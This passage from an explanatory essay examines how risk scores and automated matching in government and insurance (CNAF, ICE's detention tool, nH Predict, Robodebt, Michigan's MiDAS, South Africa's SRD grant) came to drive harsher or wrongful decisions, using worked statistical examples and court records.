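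Some of these effects come from the target itself. CNAF says that benefits above 200 euros a month necessarily raise the risk, because errors on larger payments pass 600 euros more easily. If two households are each overpaid by 10 per cent for six months, the error is 840 euros for a household on 1,400 euros a month and 120 euros for one on 200 euros. Only the household that depends more on benefits passes the 600-euro threshold and meets the target. A target set as a percentage of benefits would treat both households alike.

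Only 6 per cent of files with a guardian met the target, which CNAF attributes to the help these claimants have with their declarations. The score therefore depends partly on how well someone copes with the forms, which has little to do with honesty.

The last row of the table is the most doubtful. It applies to people who lowered the pre-filled income figure by more than 150 euros a month on average, in at least two quarterly declarations, without the agency's specialist unit having examined the changes. Some of them will have been correcting a real error in the official data. CNAF's training files predate pre-filled forms and contain no such corrections, so it used gaps between the income people had declared and the income in the official records. In the sample, 48 per cent of the files in this group met the target. But a person who forgot some income on a blank form in 2022 may be quite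 different from one who sees an official figure in 2026 and decides to change it, so the effect could be larger or smaller in use.

### What CNAF left out, and what it trained on

The rebuilt model has some safeguards. CNAF removed nationality at the start, even though some benefit rules depend on it. For other sensitive characteristics, it asked whether benefit law could explain a link with overpayments. Sex and address failed this test. The ages of children and disability benefits passed, but CNAF dropped disability benefits because they added too little to the predictions.

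CNAF also excluded previous checks and disputes, and data on how people interact with the agency, such as phone calls and website visits. Earlier versions had used the number of days a claimant logged in and the number of emails sent. La Quadrature du Net criticises those variables for relying on a possible correlation with no real theory behind it, and the new exclusions partly address that criticism.

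The training data is another strength, because its labels do not depend on whom inspectors already suspected. CNAF inspects 6,000 randomly chosen households each year, and it trained the model on the 2022 and 2023 rounds. CNAF then freezes the model for several years so that the results of checks the model prompts cannot feed back into it.

A frozen model, however, becomes outdated as benefit rules change. CNAF trained its previous model on files covering October 2015 to March 2017 and used it from late 2019 until the end of 2025. By then, the government had reformed the prime d'activité and housing support and had introduced pre-filled forms. The wording of the target stayed the same, but the rules for what counts as an overpayment changed. The new model starts out closer to current law, but it will become outdated in the same way unless CNAF replaces it sooner.

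### Who is at the top of the list

In October 2025, CNAF's statisticians gave its ethics committee a study of the households that the scores pick out. La Quadrature du Net and the other claimants put it before the court. These figures are for the 2018 model:

| Group | Share of all households, 2024 | Share of the highest 5% of scores | Share of checks prompted by the tool, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
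| Receives the RSA | 13% | 49% | 51% |
| Receives the prime d'activité | 33% | 56% | 56% |
| Receives three or more benefits | 19% | 49% | 54% |
| Single parent | 16% | 43% | 49% |
| Single mother | 14% | 40% | 45% |
| One adult, foreign national | 8% | 21% | 23% |
| Two adults, both French | 29% | 16% | 17% |

The claimants say that nearly all these disparities persist in the new model. If so, removing nationality and sex did not remove the gaps associated with them, much as leaving out race did not remove racial gaps in the American cases.

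CNAF argues that the gaps reflect real differences in risk. Most of the benefits that produce large overpayments depend on income, so a tool that looks for overpayments will select poorer households more often than richer ones. It selects households with no income less often than those with low and irregular earnings, who have more to declare and more chances to make mistakes. CNAF argues that households with no income would be checked more often if it selected people at random or by the size of their benefits. It considers the tool necessary because it has few inspectors. According to the claimants, CNAF also disputes that its own study is reliable or significant, even though the study covers everyone who claimed benefits in 2024.

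CNAF's figures allow a rough test of this defence. About 17 per cent of households in the random sample had received the RSA in the previous year. Around 32 per cent of them had a large overpayment, the model's target, compared with 15 per cent of the others, so RSA recipients accounted for roughly 30 per cent of all files with a large overpayment. In the study, they made up 49 per cent of the highest scores. The comparison is only approximate, because the figures cover different years and the scores come from the older model. It suggests that the difference in risk is real and that selecting people from the very top of a ranking magnifies it, as a high threshold did in the example of the access factor. This can happen even when every predicted probability is correct. About two thirds of the RSA recipients in the sample had no large overpayment.

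People on several benefits make more mistakes partly because the state has made those benefits complicated, and the claimants reasonably argue that this complexity cannot justify checking those people more. They also object to individual variables, such as a partner without work (an odds ratio of 1.3) or a child over 19. CNAF replies that it needs such facts to calculate what a household is owed. The claimants accept that use but object to using the same facts to decide whom to inspect. Their objection seems right as far as it goes, because a fact that affects a family's payments is not necessarily a fair reason to inspect that family.

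CNAF and the claimants also dispute how much the score matters in practice. CNAF stresses that inspectors use other information, plan their rounds to save travel and can depart from the list. The claimants cite CNAF's own table of checks, which shows that within twelve months inspectors checked 28 per cent of households with scores between 0.6 and 0.7, and 63 per cent of those above 0.9. They also cite the minutes of an ethics committee meeting, which describe checks on the top 1 per cent as almost exhaustive. Inspectors evidently have some freedom but mostly follow the ranking.

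Random checks are the obvious alternative, and committee members expected a debate about them to be hard to avoid, according to minutes from CNAF (2025). At the rate in the random sample, nearly one random check in five would find a large overpayment. CNAF's note does not give the rate for checks prompted by the tool, so it is hard to judge how much benefit the extra intrusion brings. The agency's planned comparison with random selection should make this clearer.

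### The case before the Conseil d'État

The claimants went to court in October 2024. A year later, the Defender of Rights, the French ombudsperson, submitted an opinion that their evidence was enough to raise a presumption of indirect discrimination and that CNAF had not rebutted it. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) describes this as confirmation of serious discrimination, which goes further than the passages quoted in the filings. In those passages, the ombudsperson treats sound management of public money and the fight against fraud as legitimate aims, but finds insufficient evidence that checking protected groups more often was a necessary and appropriate way to pursue them.

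Ten more organisations had joined the case by January 2026, bringing the total to 25. The claimants had challenged the 2018 model without being able to see its code. CNAF replaced that model in January 2026 with a version whose code is public, so in their filing of 30 January the claimants added a fallback request that the court end the scoring from 1 January 2026 because of the new model. They also asked CNAF again for the old code.

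The court had not ruled when the parties made these filings. It had told them the written phase would close at the end of January, and the claimants expected a public hearing in the spring, according to the Syndicat des avocats de France's *Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF* (2026).

The tool may become more important, because CNAF expects pre-filled forms to make many of its other checks obsolete and plans to move some of the freed staff to checks from the scored list. CNAF's *Bilan 2025 de la prévention et de la lutte contre la fraude* (2026) reports 29.2 million checks in 2025, fewer than the year before, and 508.8 million euros of detected fraud, up from 449.2 million. It attributes these results to a strategy based on targeting. CNAF thus still emphasizes fraud when it reports on its checks to the public, even though its model predicts overpayments.

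### Repeat reports and removals in Allegheny County

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania openly changed part of its target. Since 2016, the county has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The original version predicted how likely another report about the child was within two years if staff did not investigate, and how likely the county was to place the child in foster care in that time if they did. A version introduced in 2018 kept only the foster care prediction.

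Repeat reports are a poor measure of harm because they depend on whether someone decides to call. A hostile neighbour can call twice about a safe home, and nobody may call about a dangerous one. Foster care placement is a more serious outcome and probably a closer proxy for danger, but it also depends on officials' decisions.

Evaluations of the tool's effect on racial disparities seem to conflict, partly because they measure different things. Researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group examined how the developers built the scores. They argued that choices such as counting any past contact with jail or public mental health services could disadvantage Black families and families with disabled members. Stanford researchers commissioned by the county studied what happened once staff were using the tool, and found modest gains in accuracy and no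 increase in racial disparities.

Staff may correct for some of the scores' faults. Researchers led from Carnegie Mellon University found that by overriding the tool, hotline workers roughly halved the gap between Black and white children that the scores alone would have produced. A county that told its staff to follow the scores more closely could therefore widen the gap without changing the target.

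## How does the same score come to trigger harsher action?

The owner of a score can make it far more harmful without changing the model or its target, either by using it to act against more people or by using it to impose harsher consequences.

### A longer list

Suppose a model scores 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 meet the target. The 1,000 people with the highest scores include 300 who meet it, and the top 10,000 include 1,000 who do.

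| | Top 1,000 | Top 10,000 | The 9,000 people added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meet the target | 300 | 1,000 | 700 |
| Wrongly flagged | 700 | 9,000 | 8,300 |
| Share who meet the target | 30% | 10% | 7.8% |

An agency that moves from the short list to the long one can truthfully report that it finds more than three times as many cases. The model ranks everyone exactly as before, so its AUROC stays the same. But the number of people wrongly flagged rises from 700 to 9,000, and being on the list becomes much weaker evidence about any one person.

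Whether the longer list is worth having depends on what the agency does to the people on it. Let B be the good done by acting on someone who meets the target, and H the harm done by acting on someone who doesn't. If p is the probability that a person meets the target, acting does more good than harm when

pB > (1 − p)H, or p > H / (B + H)

For a polite letter, B might be nine times H, which puts the right threshold at 10 per cent. The 9,000 added people average 7.8 per cent, so adding all of them did more harm than good. The full list of 10,000 breaks even only because the net benefit from the first 1,000 people offsets that harm.

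If the agency replaces the letter with an action ten times as harmful to people wrongly flagged and no more useful, the right threshold rises to about 53 per cent. Even the original 1,000 people average only 30 per cent. A harsher action therefore needs a higher threshold. The American immigration authorities instead made their tool's recommendations harsher while lowering the scores at which people counted as risky.

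### The US immigration detention tool

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests people it wants to deport, and decides within 48 hours whether to hold them while their cases proceed. Since January 2013, its officers nationwide have consulted a program called the Risk Classification Assessment. Reformers hoped it would limit detention to people who were dangerous or likely to abscond.

*Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) describes how the tool works. An officer first records any special vulnerability, such as pregnancy or serious mental illness. The tool then checks whether the law requires detention regardless of risk. Next, it rates the person's danger to the public as low, medium or high, based on the number, severity and dates of past offences, mostly from an FBI database. It rates flight risk on the same scale, originally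 using factors that included family ties, property, military service, a work permit, a lawyer, a stable address and years of residence.

Each combination of the two ratings led to one of four recommendations: detain without bond, detain but allow release on bond (a payment that the person forfeits by failing to appear), refer the case to a supervisor, or release. The officer could disagree but had to give reasons, and a supervisor made the final decision.

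The tool was strict from the start. Koulish reports in *Immigration Detention in the Risk Classification Assessment Era* that up to December 2013 it recommended release for 1,558 of 228,095 people, less than 1 per cent. In 592 assessments from Baltimore, it rated 59 per cent of people a high flight risk and 5 per cent a low one. Supervisors there overrode most of the few recommendations to release.

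Those overrides helped make the tool even stricter. ICE judged it partly by how often staff disagreed with it, and they disagreed more often with lenient recommendations than with harsh ones. Recommending detention more often was therefore the easiest way to reduce disagreement. ICE changed the points for each factor, the severity of particular offences, the boundaries between risk levels and the recommendation for each combination. This is a clear case of target drift, because a tool for estimating risk increasingly predicted what supervisors already wanted to do.

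In February 2015, ICE adapted the tool to the Obama administration's new enforcement priorities. The date of entry became the main factor in flight risk, so recent arrivals could no longer get a low rating. Drug possession now produced a medium rating for danger. The tool stopped recommending bond for anyone, and it recommended release only for people rated low for both flight risk and danger. In the New York area, among people ICE could legally release, 559 received bond in 2014, 45 in 2015 and one in 2016.

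On 5 June 2017, under President Trump, ICE also removed the recommendation to release. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, attributed the change to an executive order that called for an end to "catch and release", according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. An ICE spokesperson said the tool could still give advice on bond. This seems inconsistent with the New York records, in which Koulish and Evans found no recommendation of bond after February 2015.

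ICE also cut the tool's referrals to supervisors by two thirds. The tool now recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten, so a recommendation to detain carried very little information about the person.

### Half the releases disappeared

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, measured the effect of the 2017 change with a method called regression discontinuity in time. People whom officers processed just before 5 June probably resembled those whom they processed just after it. The method estimates the trend in the release rate on each side of the date and compares the two trends where they meet:

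effect = release rate just after the change − release rate just before it

If officers were slowly becoming stricter, both trends would slope downwards without a sudden drop on 5 June. But the method fails if something else that affects releases changed abruptly at the same time.

Allowing for a trend mattered here because practice had begun to change before the software did. In New York, according to Koulish and Evans, supervisors overrode the tool for about 15 per cent of people with a low danger rating in February 2017 and almost 40 per cent in May. The rate fell quickly in June, when the new version stopped making the recommendation they had been rejecting. In a simple comparison of 2016 with 2018, some detentions that officers were already ordering on their own would have looked like effects of the software.

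Hausman found that releases, including those on bond, fell from around 10 per cent of decisions to around 5 per cent when the software changed. Officers had the same formal power to reject its recommendations as before. If they had been weighing each recommendation on its merits, they should have rejected "detain" much more often after 5 June, since it now covered people for whom the tool would have recommended release a week earlier. They rejected it only slightly more often, and supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they did.

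Even before the change, officers overrode well over half of the recommendations to release and almost none of the recommendations to detain. By contrast, in one example that Hausman cites, judges setting bail in criminal cases overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release and more than half of those to detain.

Officers may have trusted the software, or they may have taken its new settings as an order from their managers. Hausman leans towards the second explanation because ICE officers lack a judge's independence, but his study can't show which is right. It also can't separate the effect of removing the release option from the effect of changes to the flight-risk scores. ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy* quotes the plaintiffs in a New York lawsuit as saying that ICE had started to rate long-time residents as high risks. So the 5-point fall is best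 read as the effect of the whole software update. The update's effect by race or nationality is unknown, since the data include neither.

### Detention in New York, and the tool today

The New York suit, which civil liberties lawyers filed in 2020, concerned people ICE had rated low risk. ICE released about 47 per cent of them between 2013 and June 2017, but 3 per cent over roughly the next two years, according to NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*. From 2017, the New York office departed from the tool's recommendations less than 1 per cent of the time, The Intercept reported. According to the lawsuit, immigration judges later granted bond to about 40 per cent of the people ICE had detained. Many of them had already spent weeks or months in jail before a judge considered them safe to release.

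ICE disputed the allegations and said it had never had a "No-Release Policy", according to Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022). It agreed in March 2022 to consider release case by case. When the plaintiffs returned to court three years later, a federal judge found that the New York office had not changed its practices in any measurable way. Newsday gives the figures from the order:

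| Period | Released | Given bond |
|---|---|---|
| January 2013 to June 2017 | about 16% | 13% |
| June 2017 to September 2019 | under 2% | 0.1% |
| March 2022 to February 2025 | 0.8% | 0.4% |

Most of the last period fell under President Biden, so releases did not recover after either a change of government or a settlement. These figures don't measure how much the software still contributed, and by then New York officers might have kept nearly everyone in custody even without its recommendation.

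DHS closed several other AI programs by the end of 2024 but kept the detention tool, according to *Five Findings From an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security*, from Tech Policy Press. It is unclear which recommendations the current version can make. For many people, its rating may no longer matter. Under a July 2025 ICE memo, "applicants for admission", who the government says include people who entered without permission, must stay in detention unless ICE grants them a special form of parole. The memo, quoted in Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE Issues Memo Eliminating Bond Hearings for Undocumented Immigrants*, also denies them a bond hearing before an immigration judge.

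*ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants* (Villagran, 2026) reports that hundreds of federal judges have ruled against this policy. The Supreme Court agreed on 1 October 2026 to review it (CBS News, *Supreme Court to hear dispute over Trump's mandatory detention policy*, 2026). If the government wins, ICE will be able to detain low-risk people in this category openly, without needing a risk tool to recommend it.

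### From a forecast to a limit

The same score can also lead to harsher action when managers start holding staff to it. The American insurer UnitedHealth faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, a program built by its subsidiary naviHealth. The program forecasts how many days of care patients will need after they leave hospital by comparing each new patient with about six million others in its database. UnitedHealth uses it for Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of public insurance for older Americans.

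The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who fractured a leg and an ankle in 2022. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) reports that the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. The family then paid for nearly a year of care, until Lokken died. According to internal documents obtained by the news site STAT, naviHealth's 2023 target was to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the days the program forecast. Staff who missed the target risked discipline.

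One per cent is a tight margin for forecasting how long a frail person will stay. On a 20-day stay, it is less than five hours. If managers applied the target to an average instead, a coordinator with ten such patients would have two spare days in total, and a single patient with an infection could easily use up both.

Even an accurate forecast of how long patients will need care is a bad limit on how long an insurer pays for it. Suppose the program predicts the median time that similar patients need care, so half of them need longer. An insurer that stops paying on the forecast day will cut short the care of half its patients, even though the forecast is as accurate as it was when staff used it only for planning.

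UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict decides coverage. It has described the program as a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what a patient may need, and says it bases coverage decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. Even if this is true, much of the complaint could still hold, because a doctor might sign every denial while coordinators, worried about their own performance figures, choose which stays to question.

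The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" is much weaker than it sounds. The figure comes from the lawsuit and is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. By the plaintiffs' own account, only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. At that rate, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and the other 99,800 would have no appeal outcome. This is a selective labels problem, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. High reversal rates are also common without this program. Potter notes that across all Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023, patients appealed about 12 per cent of denials and won more than 80 per cent of those appeals.

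No court has yet ruled on whether the program replaced doctors' judgment. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), the remaining contract claims concern only whether UnitedHealth broke the terms of its coverage documents. UnitedHealth promised in those documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. In September 2025, the court refused to let the company begin with discovery limited to the named plaintiffs' own cases.

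In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to January 2017. *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*, also from Becker's, lists among them internal analyses of nH Predict and the performance reviews and pay records of care coordinators and medical directors. The staff records could be the most revealing, because they should show whether employees' pay or jobs depended on the forecast. In August, the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence, according to the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026).

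### New categories and new uses

The most serious allegations of this kind concern Lavender, an Israeli military system. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, citing anonymous intelligence officers, reported that Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. They reported that the army had a category of human targets previously reserved for senior commanders, and extended it to operatives of any rank after the attacks of 7 October 2023. They also reported that the number of people marked for attack depended on where officers set the cut-off, and peaked at 37,000. The Israeli military denies using an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and says that analysts must examine each target independently. If the reporting is right, the army widened the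 category and lowered the cut-off while making a high rating grounds for a lethal attack.

A score can also trigger harsher action in a more ordinary way, when an agency reuses it for a different decision. ICE's Hurricane Score rates from 1 to 5 how likely people are to abscond from a supervision programme, in which they live at home and report to officers or wear tracking devices. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) lists the score as deployed and says officers consider it when they review a person's level of supervision. People cannot appeal. But Mackler (2026), in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*, calls the score "previously used", so its current status is uncertain.

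According to Tech Policy Press, ICE uses the Hurricane Score and the detention tool to decide on release from detention as well as on electronic monitoring, but DHS's entry for the score mentions only supervision. The model was trained on closed cases from the supervision programme. Those cases contain no outcomes for people whom ICE never released, and may be a poor guide to how such people would behave. A mistake would also do much more harm in decisions about release, where a misleading 5 could keep someone locked up, than in supervision, where it might mean reporting more often.

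Mackler worries that models built for immigration enforcement will be used on citizens, since this would require only access to different data. That is a prediction, but it is easy to run an existing model on new people, and it will return a score even if nobody has tested it on them.

### Does it matter whether anyone decided?

ICE deliberately changed its policy when it removed the release option from its software. Its earlier adjustments are harder to classify because staff chose each one, often to bring the tool closer to supervisors' decisions, but perhaps nobody intended the tool to have less and less to do with risk. In other systems, the threshold may stay the same while the action it triggers becomes more severe.

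Whether harsher action results from a decision or from gradual drift can matter a great deal when a detained person seeks release. A decision has a date and somebody responsible for it, and lawyers can ask whether that person had the authority to make it. The New York plaintiffs could point to a version of the software that lacked an option that earlier versions had. People harmed by gradual drift may have to prove from statistics alone that anything changed, using data that the agency holds.

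A deliberate change has this advantage only if people can find out about it. According to The Intercept, people ICE detained in New York received a form that showed the agency's decision but not their risk ratings. Their lawyers obtained the data only after suing for it.

Hausman suggests that agencies should make policy changes through algorithms as openly as they make any others. Here, that would have meant announcing in June 2017 that the tool would no longer recommend anyone's release. The tool was still called a risk assessment after ICE had stopped it from recommending release for even the lowest risks, and the law still required an individual decision in these cases. ICE could fairly defend using software by arguing that an elected government is entitled to make detention policy stricter and that software applies the policy more consistently than thousands of officers would, but this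 argument doesn't justify keeping the change quiet.

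## How does a reason to check someone become proof against them?

ICE's officers could reject their software's recommendations, but in benefit systems in Australia, Michigan and South Africa, a mismatch between two records or a deposit in a bank account could decide a case against someone unless they disproved it. Turning a reason to check someone into proof against them required only fixed rules that a clerk could have applied with a calculator, not machine learning.

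A mismatch between income records is a good reason to check a claim. An employer may report more income than a claimant declared because the claimant hid some, because the employer made a mistake, or because the two figures cover different periods. A clerk can find out which by making enquiries. If the agency keeps matching records but stops making enquiries, a mismatch leads straight to a debt or a refusal.

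### How Robodebt turned true records into false debts

Robodebt is the nickname of a debt recovery scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019. For years before the scheme, the department had compared claimants' declared income with tax records. Each year, its staff selected about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the claimant and, if the difference remained unexplained, required the employer to provide detailed pay records. The department decided whether to raise a debt only after these checks.

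A royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces much of the report's overview. The department treated the employer's figure as the main evidence of income and told claimants to go online to explain any discrepancy. If they didn't reply, or didn't give an explanation that the department accepted, the software divided the income evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had given, which was often the whole tax year. Some claimants confirmed the annual figure online because it was correct, with no warning that the department would then average it.

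The law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose someone earns $26,000 in the first half of the year, loses the job and lives on benefits for the second half. A year has 26 fortnights, so the software calculates

26,000 / 26 = $1,000 a fortnight

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | $2,000 | $0 |
| Earnings after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |

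Suppose a simplified benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. A person who earned nothing and received the full $500 was paid correctly and owes nothing. If the software wrongly attributes $1,000 of earnings to them each fortnight, it calculates a $400 overpayment each time. Over 13 fortnights, that comes to $5,200, and the scheme's 10 per cent penalty raises the bill to $5,720.

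Both records in this example are accurate. The employer paid $26,000 that year, and the claimant truthfully declared no income while on benefits. Robodebt's error arose when the software used a yearly total to determine what someone earned in a given fortnight, so cleaning the data would not have fixed it. Averaging is safe only for people with steady earnings. An expert report to the commission, which its author summarises in Austaxpolicy, identifies students as a group for whom averaging gives wrong results, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

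### Savings and the burden of proof

The government expected its budget package to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. The department planned to review 866,857 discrepancies from three tax years, which would have taken 43 years at the old rate of 20,000 a year. The expected gross savings from these reviews were $1.1 billion, or about $1,270 each, which would not pay for many hours of an officer's time. The commission found that moving the process online, with as little staff involvement as possible, was critical to the savings. Staff decided to leave the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

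The estimate was also weak because it treated hundreds of thousands of discrepancies as debts, although officers had already reviewed the most promising files from those years and had probably recovered most of the money. True cases were rarer among the remaining files, as they were among the 9,000 people added to the longer list in the earlier example.

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the way officials assessed income would not change. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) described a "drive for savings" and a "pervasive sense of pressure" on managers. It recommended that the two agencies now responsible document the assumptions behind any savings they expect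 from compliance measures.

The scheme also reversed the burden of proof. Claimants had to reconstruct their earnings from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so the department had reason to expect averaging would decide most cases. By 27 January 2017, it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

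The government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). It kept claiming debts even though a tribunal had repeatedly rejected income averaging as a basis for them. The judge noted many documented deaths connected with the debts.

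An earlier settlement in 2021 provided $112 million. In June 2026, the court approved a second one worth up to $548.5 million, of which $475 million is compensation. SBS reported that about 125,000 people had registered for a share. Most can choose between a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750 and an individual assessment, and the last payments should arrive by July 2028. People get nothing if they received a letter and the department then calculated their debt from income details they supplied. The settlement compensates people for debts based on averaging, but not for having to answer questions about a mismatch.

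### Michigan: from a mismatch to an intention

Robodebt's 10 per cent penalty was based on the assumption that the claimant had failed to report a change in income. Michigan's unemployment agency automated a more serious inference, that claimants had committed fraud. Its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) issued fraud findings without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015, in cases going back as far as 2007, according to Government Technology.

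When an employer's information conflicted with a claim, MiDAS could stop payment and send the claimant a questionnaire about the conflict and whether they had deliberately misled the agency. If the claimant did not reply in time, the system could treat the silence as grounds for a finding of fraud. Michigan Public (2016) reported that people then had 30 days to contest the finding or risk losing wages or tax refunds worth up to four times the disputed sum. The state's Auditor General found that many had never received notice.

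Silence is weak evidence even when letters arrive. Suppose that 30 per cent of people who get a questionnaire have lied to the agency, and that 70 per cent of the liars ignore it, compared with 55 per cent of everyone else. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a silent person lied are

(0.30 / 0.70) × (0.70 / 0.55) ≈ 0.55

The probability is now about 35 per cent, only five points higher than before. With these invented rates, about 60 per cent of people would fail to reply, much as in the Australian pilots. If most silence comes from letters sent to old addresses or unused online accounts, liars and honest people will be about equally likely to fail to reply, and silence will be no evidence of lying.

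The state's first review covered 22,427 of the 53,633 cases that MiDAS had flagged as fraud in this period. Of those reviewed, 20,965, or 93 per cent, were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). A larger review covered 62,784 findings against people who had not appealed. The agency reversed about 44,000 of these and refunded $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). The State of Michigan also reported how many cases had involved an investigator and what share of those it reversed, so subtraction gives the figures for the computer alone.

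| Who made the finding | Findings | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | about 34,000 (85%) |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | about 9,900 (44%) |
| Total | 62,784 | about 44,000 (70%) |

These figures are much better evidence than the "90% error rate" in the nH Predict lawsuit, because they cover people who hadn't appealed. The lower rate for cases with an investigator suggests that human involvement helped, although the agency may have sent investigators a different kind of case. The agency still later reversed nearly half of the findings in those cases.

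In most of the reversed cases, according to the state, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. An earlier progress report, the State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), found that only 5 per cent of reversals involved no overpayment. The mismatches were therefore often a sound reason to look for an overpayment, and MiDAS mainly went wrong at the next step, when it inferred intent. In some cases it also made an error similar to Robodebt's. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency later discovered that people had not earned those wages in the weeks they claimed benefits.

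Michigan agreed to sweeping reforms in 2017, according to Bridge Michigan. In October 2022, the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action by people it had wrongly accused.

### South Africa: a bank deposit in place of need

In South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, the same shift happens when people apply. The government created the grant in May 2020 for adults who had no work during the pandemic. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23, to people with incomes of R624 a month or less. The regulations let the social security agency, SASSA, test applicants' need with a declaration, a questionnaire and a "proxy means test", which checks applicants against government databases and examines their bank accounts.

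The bank check counted money coming in, whatever it was for. A woman with no income whose brother sends her R700 for their mother's medicine would be over the limit that month. If she passes the money to a cousin who has also applied, the same R700 could disqualify both of them. The database checks could also go wrong because the records could be out of date. The applicants in a court case against the government cited a 2021 study that described the unemployment data as more than one to two years old. It estimated that the checks wrongly rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or about 35 per cent.

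New regulations in April 2022 made the bank check decisive whenever it conflicted with the databases. Between March and April, approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million, according to the High Court of South Africa's judgment in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). The bank check doesn't explain the whole fall, because the government had also cut the income limit from R595 to R350 and restricted applications to an online form, and the number of applications fell by almost half.

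The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants brought the case. In January 2025, the High Court held that "income" means money a person regularly receives from work or investments, and that "financial support" means regular support from the state or from someone with a duty to provide it, so a single gift or loan counts as neither. The judge found that the government excluded people who deserved the grant by reading these terms more widely, and that it did so deliberately to save money. The ruling also invalidated the regulations that authorised the automated bank and database checks, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

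However, the judge allowed SASSA to keep asking on the application form about all money received in the past month, including gifts. The answers could help SASSA determine whether somebody had a real income. SASSA's mistake was to count every deposit as income without finding out why the person had received it.

Appeals did little to correct this because the regulations barred applicants from submitting new evidence. An applicant who hadn't said on the original form that a deposit was a loan could not show it on appeal, and the form had no place for such evidence. Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that the applicants later told the appeal court that SASSA's system rejected 99 per cent of internal appeals. In Michigan, by contrast, the Auditor General found that only 8 per cent of fraud findings survived an appeal. The South African figure is weak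 evidence that the original refusals were right, since people could not introduce facts that might have changed the result. During the High Court case, the government conceded that its appeal process was too narrow.

On 25 August 2026, the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's challenge to the ruling. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the court had not given judgment by 25 November. About 8 million people receive the grant, which the government has extended to March 2028. The government's plan for a permanent replacement is on hold until the court rules.

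### The case for automated matching

South Africa's Treasury argued that any state that pays out public money needs safeguards against fraud and error, and that no other method proves individual income as reliably as bank records. Without the bank check, it said, the grant would in effect become universal. *South Africa: Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026) reports that the Treasury told the appeal judges the changes ordered by the High Court could cost up to R139 billion a year. The High Court accepted the need for safeguards, and checking millions of applications by hand would be slow and expensive. But the Treasury's claim that everyone who passes the bank check is clearly among the neediest covers only the people SASSA approves. Even if that claim is true, the check could still reject millions of people who are just as poor.

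Automation also makes decisions more consistent, because software applies the same rule to identical files that two clerks might treat differently. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that an expert told the Australian commission automation could make services more accurate and efficient as well as cheaper. Consistency is valuable when the rule is right, as when an agency checks whether somebody already receives a benefit that rules out another. Robodebt, however, consistently gave the same result to people whom the law treated differently. Averaging made a worker who earned $1,000 every fortnight look identical to one who earned $26,000 in six months, and the errors fell on the people with irregular work.

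The agencies have a stronger case when they say that matching finds real overpayments. Most of Michigan's reversed cases involved a real overpayment, and the Australian settlement has a category for people who turned out to owe at least as much as the government had taken. An agency that gave up matching would miss such cases. But a fairly weak suspicion can justify a polite question and not a debt with a penalty, so the agency could keep matching and have staff make enquiries before imposing a debt or a refusal, as Australia had done for years.

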